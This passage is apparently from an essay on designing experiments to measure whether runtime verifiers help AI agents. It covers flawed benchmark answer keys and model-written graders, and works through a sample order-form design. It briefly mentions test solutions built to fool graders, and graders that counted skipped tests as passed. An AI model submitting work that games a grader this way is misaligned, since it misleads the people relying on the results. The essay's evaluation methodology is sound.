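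Repeating the same tasks doesn't fully replace using more tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so 9,500 runs would mean 19 attempts at each. Those runs would measure precisely how much the verifier helps on these 500 tasks, but a larger set of tasks would give better evidence of whether it helps as much on other software.

### Faulty tasks

Large samples don't help if the answer key is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found that errors in τ-bench's answers limited any agent to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions left out details the agent needed. The corrected version is τ-Bench Verified.

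If no agent can pass 30% of a benchmark's tasks, a gain of 10 percentage points on the other tasks will appear as a gain of 7 overall. Other faults can make a good verifier look harmful. In one shop task, the reference solution exchanges a product for the same product, although the shop's policy requires a different option of the product. A verifier that enforced the policy would block the only answer the benchmark accepts. After correcting the airline tasks, Cuadron and colleagues measured larger gains from their safeguard for Qwen3-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.

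SWE-bench Verified has similar faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share among the other 362 is probably lower. But a verifier can help most on problems that agents often fail, so the flawed tests are concentrated where they most distort the results of such an experiment.

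### Faulty graders

Experimenters increasingly have models write the programs that grade a task. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 222 tasks from six benchmarks. For each task, a model received the instructions and environment and wrote a program to judge finished solutions. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, which included correct alternatives, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the grader.

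All 19 models wrote programs that were too strict. On average, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. For example, GPT-6 Astra's program for a credit-card request had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions.

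If the grader makes the same share of mistakes in both arms, the effect on an experiment is easy to calculate:

measured gain = true gain × (share of valid solutions accepted + share of invalid solutions rejected − 1)

With a common set of tools, GPT-6 Astra's programs accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. These error rates would shrink a true gain by a factor of 0.62, so a gain of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.2 and take about two and a half times as many runs to detect. Yin and colleagues constructed the test solutions behind these figures, and real attempts will contain a different mix of solutions.

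The grader's mistakes will differ between the two arms if the grader and the runtime verifier are based on the same misunderstanding. The verifier then pushes the agent towards answers that the grader wrongly accepts, and the measured gain is too large. Using one model to write both programs makes a shared misunderstanding more likely.

Human-written graders can be wrong too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of faults in the original graders. The 45 included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those 37, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

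Some of the checks they used take little enough effort to include in any experiment. They ran each grader twice on the same solution to see whether the verdict changed. They also made sure the test solutions could expose a grader that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. Finally, they altered one rule in the grader and checked whether the verdict on any test solution changed. If no verdict changes, the test solutions don't cover that rule.

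### Inserted errors and natural errors

An experimenter can insert errors, as in fault injection, to control where they occur and how often. This works well for measuring the detection rate for one kind of error at a time, but the overall rate depends on the mix of errors inserted. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of malformed entries and 40% of wrong products. If the experimenter inserts equal numbers of both, the verifier will catch about 68% of them. If 90% of the agent's own errors are wrong products and the rest are malformed entries, it will catch only about 46% in use.

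Natural errors may also be harder to catch than inserted errors of the same kind. An agent tends to go wrong on confusing steps, which may confuse the verifier too, while inserted errors can also fall on easy steps. An experimenter can use inserted errors to learn what the verifier misses and how well the agent repairs each kind of error, but should use the agent's own errors to estimate the overall gain from checking.

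To measure the effect of inserting a rejection into an agent's run, the runs with and without it must be in the same situation when it comes. In one experiment in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, the runs without an inserted rejection followed the agent's own path through the task, so the two groups were in different situations at that point. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can't isolate the rejection's effect. Running the agent from the same saved state, once with the rejection and once without, would solve the problem.

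### A small complete design

The order form is enough to test both dependency and decision points. Each form has 24 lines, and 8 of them, at random positions, are decision points. Every line locks when the agent fills it in, and the verifier checks an entry before it locks. The generator makes a separate and a chained version from each of 220 seeds, which gives 440 forms. Running all eight arms on every form takes 3,520 runs.

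The verifier is a language model that can read the catalogue and the rule. In the arms with targeted and random steps, it checks 8 lines per form. The empty requests go to the same 8 lines as the targeted checks. If the form is rejected at the end, the agent may start over once with a new form.

Suppose a pilot finds that the agent gets 2% of ordinary lines and 10% of decision points wrong. The verifier catches 80% of errors, the agent repairs 60% of those, and false alarms cause no new errors. These are the results to expect in five of the arms:

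| Arm | Forms with no errors | Wrong lines per separate form | Wrong lines per chained form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 31% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 8 random lines | 38% | 0.9 | 9 |
| 8 decision points | 47% | 0.7 | 7 |
| Every line | 55% | 0.6 | 6 |
| Oracle on every line | 63% | 0.4 | 5 |

Detecting a difference between 47% and 38% takes about 430 forms per arm if using the same forms in both arms doesn't help, so 440 are enough. Comparing how many wrong lines checks prevent on chained and separate forms takes about 200 forms of each kind. Detecting smaller differences, such as between 55% and 63%, would take either more forms or runs that share their beginnings.

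If the 8 targeted checks produce clearly more error-free forms than the 8 random ones, and also remove more wrong entries, then decision points matter for where to check. If the two arms do equally well, the agent may handle the ambiguous lines as well as the others, or the verifier may be unable to judge them. To find out which, the experimenter should compare the agent's error rate and the verifier's detection rate on the two kinds of line. The targeted arm has an advantage because the generator knows where the decision points are. In real work, a program or a score would have to find them and would miss some.

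Dependencies matter if the same checks prevent many more wrong lines on chained forms than on separate ones. In the table, checks on the decision points prevent nearly 3 wrong lines per chained form and 0.4 per separate form, although they remove the same share of the agent's errors on both. If the checks remove a smaller share of errors on chained forms, chaining also makes errors harder to catch or repair. If the agent makes more new errors after its first mistake on a chained form, its earlier wrong entries may be causing them, as in the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues.

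The remaining arms test whether the verifier's judgement causes the improvement. Success with empty requests should stay near 31%. If it rises as much as with real verdicts, the agent benefits from reconsidering and the verifier's judgement adds nothing. If extra attempts do as well as the checks, the team may not need a verifier. If even the oracle barely helps, the agent isn't repairing the errors it is told about, so a more accurate verifier wouldn't help either.
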